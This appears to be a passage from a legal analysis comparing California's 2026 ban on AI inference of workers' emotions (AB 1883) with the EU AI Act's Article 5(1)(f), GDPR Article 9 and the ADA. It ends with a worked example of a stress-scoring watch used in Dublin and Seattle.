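The law also covers "predictions", which protects a clerk where the ADA does not. A Californian employer that forecast her low mood for next year would be predicting an emotional state, so it could not use the railway's defence in *Shell*.

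The law does not prohibit tools that infer physical conditions, such as diabetes from bathroom visits or pregnancy from heart rate and skin temperature, because these conditions are not emotions. Inferring tiredness is probably outside the ban as well, although a vendor that reports "stress" or "burnout" would be taking a risk. Oddly, the law bars an employer from using software to infer that a clerk is annoyed but not from using the same software to infer that she is pregnant.

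### Whether heart rate is neural data

Neural data is information that is generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information". A headband that records brain waves collects neural data. The privacy committee's example was SmartCap, which is sold to mining companies to detect fatigue.

Heart rate is probably not neural data. Nerves help control the heart, but a watch measures the pulse in the wrist, and any conclusion about the nervous system drawn from the pulse is an inference from nonneural information. The March draft supports this reading, since it listed heart rate and skin conductance under emotion recognition and dealt with neural data separately. Skin conductance is less clear, because it rises when nerves activate the sweat glands.

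Under California's 2026 law, an employer may collect workers' heart rates but may not use AI to infer mood from them. After *Indergard*, the ADA gives workers more protection against the collection itself.

### The safety clause

Under the law's least clear sentence, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two prohibited uses.

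Barnes & Thornburg reads this sentence as allowing employers to use tools for safety or any other purpose, as long as the tools do neither of the prohibited things. On that reading the sentence has no effect, because the law would allow those tools without it.

An employer would argue that the condition applies only to the words "or otherwise", so a tool used for safety is lawful even if it reads emotions or brain waves. The comma favours this reading, and courts usually prefer readings that give each phrase an effect. The drafting history also supports the employer, because until July the clause allowed safety tools only if their AI made none of the forbidden inferences, and legislators struck out that requirement. The clerk's lawyers would answer that the legislators merely shortened it, and that the committees described the July amendments as narrowing the list of bans, not as creating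 a general exemption for safety.

The difference would decide whether a mine may use SmartCap. It matters less for a camera that watches a bus driver's eyelids, since drowsiness is not an emotion and the camera does not measure nerve activity. It could matter a great deal in an office if the clerk's employer said it scored her mood to prevent suicide or violence. Even on its own reading, the employer would have to show that it actually used the tool to ensure safety, which would be hard if her line manager received the scores alongside her sales figures.

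A separate exemption covers developing aircraft and products for defence, national security, the military or space, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

### Who can enforce the ban

The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state agency that enforces wage laws, may investigate, issue citations and go to court. Until late August, the bill said the commissioner "shall" enforce it. Public prosecutors may also bring cases, but their general power to enforce the Labor Code expires on 1 January 2029, two years after the ban begins, unless the legislature renews it.

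Neither enforcer is certain to be active. According to the Assembly's fiscal analysis, the commissioner mainly handles wages and related retaliation, and this kind of rule is outside the office's usual work. Senate staff estimated that enforcement would cost about $2.5 million a year. The state's Department of Justice told the Assembly that it was unlikely to bring cases under the bill.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations. An early draft set the amount "per employee", but Bryan removed those words in April. A firm that scored the mood of 1,000 employees every week for a year might owe $500 if a court treated the whole programme as one violation, $500,000 if it counted each employee once, and $26 million if it counted every score.

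Before August, a worker could have sued for damages caused by a violation. The clerk can now complain to the commissioner, but she cannot sue for damages herself under this law. She may still be able to sue under the Labor Code Private Attorneys General Act, which a Senate fiscal analysis mentions. That act lets employees seek civil penalties on behalf of themselves, their colleagues and the state. The new ban is in the Labor Code, carries a civil penalty and contains no exclusion from the act. A leftover sentence also refers to a penalty that "an employee" may recover. The employer would reply that the legislature deliberately removed her right to sue.

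She would first have to learn that the software exists, and the final law has no notice requirement. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions, criticising its "unfocused notification requirements". A separate 2026 bill, AB 1898, would have required 90 days' notice of workplace AI tools, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it.

California's consumer privacy law partly fills this gap. Since 2023 it has given workers at larger for-profit companies, such as those with more than $25 million in annual revenue, the right to see the personal information their employer holds about them. According to the Senate labour committee, that information includes inferences about their characteristics and abilities. The clerk could therefore see her scores if she thought to ask and the firm answered honestly.

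### Privacy law as the model, and other legislation

The Assembly committee analyses of AB 1883 do not mention the ADA. They discuss the bill in relation to the right to privacy in California's constitution and the state's eavesdropping and consumer privacy laws. They cite the Fair Employment and Housing Act only for its list of protected groups and its ban on discrimination, although the same section also restricts employers' medical inquiries. Legislators wrote a rule much like the ADA's and then removed it, apparently without discussing the ADA's version. A comparison might have helped them, because they could have used the ADA's business necessity test to answer the complaint that a flat ban left no room for legitimate uses.

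A second California law, SB 947, may cover some of what was removed from AB 1883. Newsom signed it on the same day (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026), and it applies from 1 July 2027. It regulates automated decision systems, which the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) says include statistical modelling as well as products sold as AI. The June version barred employers from using such a system to infer a worker's protected status, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). If the signed law includes that clause, it would cover the clerk's depression estimate and a prediction of pregnancy. It may not, since the same clause had already been removed from AB 1883.

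In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California called the new worker protections "first-in-the-nation".

AB 1883 does not override city or county ordinances that protect employees at least as well as it does, although business groups had asked for a single statewide rule. Los Angeles or San Francisco could therefore pass the ban on inferring disability that the Senate removed from the bill.

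## The European Union's ban on inferring workers' emotions

California's ban on inferring employees' emotions starts in January 2027. The European Union (EU) has had one since 2 February 2025, under Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans a few AI practices and sets conditions for others. The article forbids companies to sell or use AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

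The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not include the ban in its 2021 proposal, and it was added later, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which makes the software unreliable, and workers are in a weak position to object to it. As in California, the ban applies regardless of the tool's accuracy.

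EU data protection law separately restricts what employers may do with workers' health data, including data that reveals health only indirectly. It covers conditions that the emotion ban does not, such as pregnancy complications and diabetes.

### Typing rhythm and written words

The European Commission gives the fullest account of the ban in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

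The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, meaning data that technical processing extracts from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not use that term, and *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) points out that it does not repeat the biometric limit. The Commission still interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, so that its scope is similar to that of the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

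The ban still protects the clerk because the Commission interprets biometric data broadly, to include voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and keystrokes. One of its examples of a banned system infers emotions from how a person types, so software that scores her mood from how long she holds down each key falls within the ban.

The Commission puts the analysis of written text outside the ban, so an employer barred from measuring a worker's typing rhythm could instead run a model over the wording of her emails. This has an odd result for the depression tool that Karlin and colleagues tested, which combined a voice model with a transcript model. In an EU workplace, the voice model would be unlawful under the ban and the transcript model would probably fall outside it, although both predict the same questionnaire score.

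The Commission's reading has some support in the preamble, which specifically criticises inferences from biometric data. A worker's lawyer would answer that legislators could have used a defined term in the ban but chose different words, and that an employee is no freer to object to software that reads her emails than to software that listens to her calls. The CJEU may eventually have to decide between these readings, but until then regulators are likely to follow the Commission, as Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, does in *Forbudt brug af AI*, its public summary of the ban.

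### Emotion, illness and fatigue

The Commission wants "emotions" to be read broadly. The preamble's examples include happiness, sadness, anger, shame and satisfaction, and a vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Software may record that an employee is smiling but may not infer that she is happy.

The Commission's call-centre example bears directly on products like Cogito's. A call centre may not use webcams or voice recognition to track its agents' emotions, but it may track its customers' emotions, for instance to help agents cope with angry callers. It may also use emotion recognition to train agents, if the results never reach the people responsible for HR and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion. Cogito's software has reported to supervisors which agents received the most prompts. If those prompts depended on the agents' emotions, this reporting would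 be hard to fit within the training exception.

Verint's employee score has a similar problem, because the Commission says employers may not use emotion recognition to assess job satisfaction. If the score draws on agents' voices, a European call centre would take a serious risk by using it.

Pain and fatigue are physical states, so the ban does not apply to software that detects them. The Commission adds that "identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition". An employer could therefore use AI to look for signs of sleep apnoea, diabetes or pregnancy without breaching Article 5(1)(f). California left the same gap when it dropped disability from its bill.

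The Commission lists a system for detecting burnout or depression at work among its examples of what remains prohibited. An employer could quote the Commission's sentence about sickness in defence of the clerk's weekly estimate, because depression is an illness as well as a matter of mood, but the Commission would be unlikely to accept that defence.

### The medical and safety exception

The Commission interprets the exception for medical reasons narrowly and rejects the argument that a firm may monitor burnout to protect its workers' health. It limits therapeutic uses to medical devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. It also says that an employer may not monitor general stress levels on health or safety grounds.

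The ban's exception covers some uses. An employer may provide emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism, or to make work more accessible to people who are blind or deaf. It may also measure stress or lack of concentration where these would create a specific danger, such as around hazardous machines or chemicals. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use the exception to prevent theft.

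Even when monitoring has a medical or safety purpose, the employer must keep it to what is strictly necessary, limit how long it lasts and whom it covers, and check whether something less intrusive would work. The employer may not reuse the data to judge performance. These conditions resemble the business necessity test in *Conroy*, under which a check also can't be broader than it needs to be. But an employer can cite egregious absenteeism under *Conroy*, whereas the Commission says that necessity depends on the medical or safety purpose and not on the employer's own "needs".

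### Fines and inspections

Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a call-centre operator with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. California's penalty is at most $500 per violation. The EU ban also binds vendors, and it protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

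National authorities enforce the ban, and they have barely started. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case about AI laboratories, not employers, as the first real test of the EU's AI rules. No regulator appears to have announced a fine for emotion recognition at work.

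### Health data that the employer infers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 9 forbids organisations to process certain sensitive kinds of personal data, including health data, unless a listed exception applies. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, such as collecting, storing, analysing or sharing it. The GDPR therefore avoids the ADA's difficulty of deciding whether the employer has asked a question or required a test.

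The CJEU ruled in 2022 that Article 9 covers information that emerges through "deduction or cross-referencing", as well as data that states a sensitive fact openly. The case, C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials and the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online. They named the person's spouse or partner, which could reveal the person's sexual orientation. Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories* explains that the court treated the declarations as sensitive data for that reason.

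The ruling was about sexual orientation, but Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* notes that the same reasoning covers health. The clerk's weekly estimate would be health data as soon as the software produced it.

Her raw keystroke log may also be health data, but this is less certain. The court's test is whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal" something sensitive. If that included anything from which a good enough model could infer an illness, Article 9 would cover almost every workplace record. Detecting depression in a list of key timings requires a model, whereas anyone could infer sexual orientation from a partner's name. The question matters little for an employer that has already bought the model, because using it produces a score, which is itself health data.

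Later rulings removed two defences that employers still have under the ADA. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is incorrect and the company did not set out to obtain it. A firm therefore could not defend the clerk's score by arguing that it was inaccurate or that it came with a productivity package. In 2024 the court held that online orders for medicines sold only by pharmacies are health data, even though the buyer may have ordered them for someone else. By contrast, the workers in *Dura* had to persuade a jury that the names of their medicines revealed anything about their health.

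### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

A person can lift the Article 9 ban by giving explicit consent, but an employer would find it difficult to get valid consent from its staff because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Its preamble says that consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and that it should not count where there is a clear imbalance of power.

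Employment is the standard example of such an imbalance. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 consent guidelines that employers should not rely on consent for most uses of workers' data, because workers are unlikely to feel able to refuse. The Board accepts consent where refusing has no consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and staff who do not want to appear can work at similar desks elsewhere for the day. Denmark's data protection authority cited the same imbalance when it made employee monitoring a priority for its 2026 inspections, according to GRC Report's *Denmark's Data Protection Authority Draws a Hard Line on AI*.

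"Voluntary" in US wellness law also means that workers can refuse, but Americans have argued over how large the penalty for refusing may be. The EEOC once accepted a penalty of 30% of the cost of self-only insurance cover, and Yale charged $25 a week, or $1,300 a year. Under the GDPR, a worker who loses that much by refusing has plainly suffered a detriment. The European Data Protection Board does not rule out every incentive, but an employer that offers one has to prove that consent was still free. Workers can also withdraw their consent later, and the employer must then stop the processing that relied on it.

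Other exceptions in Article 9 let an employer process health data where employment or safety law requires it, or for occupational medicine, which includes assessing whether an employee is fit to work. Data processed for occupational medicine must stay with someone bound by professional secrecy, so a company doctor could hold information about the clerk's depression that her manager could not see. The ADA's separate medical files serve a similar purpose.

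In a footnote to its guidelines on the AI Act, the Commission says that emotion recognition systems that qualify for the medical or safety exception "will require also consent" under data protection law. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's view, and a cautious employer would look for another exception in Article 9. Consent does not make a banned system legal, because Article 5(1)(f) makes no exception for workers who agree.

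### What the digital omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. The part that amends the AI Act became law on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. These amendments did not change the ban on inferring workers' emotions. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says they rolled back nothing that already applied and added two bans to Article 5. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the added bans cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

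The amendments do help employers that use emotion recognition lawfully. The Act classes such systems as "high-risk" and imposes duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. The amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a factory that monitors stress around dangerous machines has sixteen more months to comply. It must already tell workers that the system is in use, because the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

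The part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and will now negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. As of December 2026, Article 9 therefore still reads as it did when the CJEU interpreted it.

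The Commission's proposal would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems, provided that developers try to keep sensitive data out. This would not obviously help a firm whose software is meant to produce health data. Workers may have more to fear from other changes. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights and could make the misuse of data at work harder to uncover. Uber drivers, for example, have used their right to see their data to defend their rights at work.

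*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaked drafts of a planned Quality Jobs Act would stop employers from using AI on workers' brain data, with exceptions for fatigue and safety monitoring.

The other, a 2024 directive on platform work, is already law, and the Commission's guidelines list it as applying from December 2026. It protects people such as couriers and drivers who get their work through an app, and bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to infer a worker's disability, state of health or emotional state.

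### A stress-scoring watch in Dublin and Seattle

Suppose the clerk's employer has offices in Dublin and Seattle and orders staff in both to wear a watch that measures their pulse. Software turns each worker's readings into a stress score out of 100, which their manager receives every evening.

In Dublin the firm would have almost no defence. The Commission counts heartbeat as biometric data, and one of its examples of a banned practice is using AI-enabled devices to measure employees' anxiety from their stress levels. The firm's best argument is that stress is a physical state, like fatigue, since climbing stairs also raises the pulse. The Commission treats stress monitoring as needing the safety exception, which implies that the ban covers it, but the CJEU has not ruled on this. Even if the firm won that argument, it would still need an Article 9 exception for a score that reveals information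 about its workers' health.

In Seattle, the clerk would first have to show that the watch is a medical examination. *Indergard* would help her, because the test in that case included a heart rate reading. The firm would compare the watch to a polygraph, which the EEOC does not consider medical. If she won on that question, the firm would have to show business necessity, which an office probably could not do. She might get the same result as her Dublin colleague, but only after winning arguments that he does not need to make.

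The two systems differ most if the watch is optional. The Seattle firm could offer it through a voluntary health programme that met the wellness rules, but the Dublin firm could not, even if every worker agreed and managers saw only team averages, because the software would still infer each person's stress before averaging it. This is a drawback for workers who would like the help. The Commission allows emotion inference for private training, which suggests that an employer might lawfully provide a watch whose scores only the wearer can see, but the Commission also lists assessing employees' well-being among the prohibited uses.

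| What the watch does | EU law | ADA | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores office workers' stress on the employer's orders | Banned | Probably a medical examination, which an office would struggle to justify | EU |
| Scores stress for volunteers, with group figures for the employer | Banned | Lawful if the programme meets the wellness rules | EU |
| Warns of stress around dangerous machines | Lawful if strictly necessary, with no other use of the data | Lawful if the employer shows business necessity | EU, on reusing the data |
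| Scores fatigue | Outside the emotion ban, but the GDPR may apply | Possibly a medical examination | Depends on the use |
| Looks for signs of heart disease | Outside the emotion ban, but Article 9 applies | A medical examination, so the employer must show business necessity | ADA, where national law permits routine checks |

The last row reflects a difference in outlook. Article 9 leaves room for occupational medicine, and some member states use it extensively. French law, for example, gives every employee a check-up with an occupational health service at least once every five years. The ADA would not normally let an American employer require the same check-up for its office staff. The ADA also forbids any medical examination before a job offer, even if the applicant consents.

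The ADA can also be stricter about fatigue. A vendor could rename its stress score "fatigue" and argue that Article 5(1)(f) no longer covers it, though the Commission would presumably look at what the software infers rather than the label. The new name would change little under the ADA in Seattle, because the watch would still record the clerk's pulse.

The Dublin worker is also much more likely to learn what the watch does, because the GDPR requires his employer to tell him what data it collects and why, and to give him a copy if he asks. He can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation. The CJEU has held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, much as several American appeals courts require more than a bare violation of the ADA. But the CJEU has also held that the damage need not be serious.
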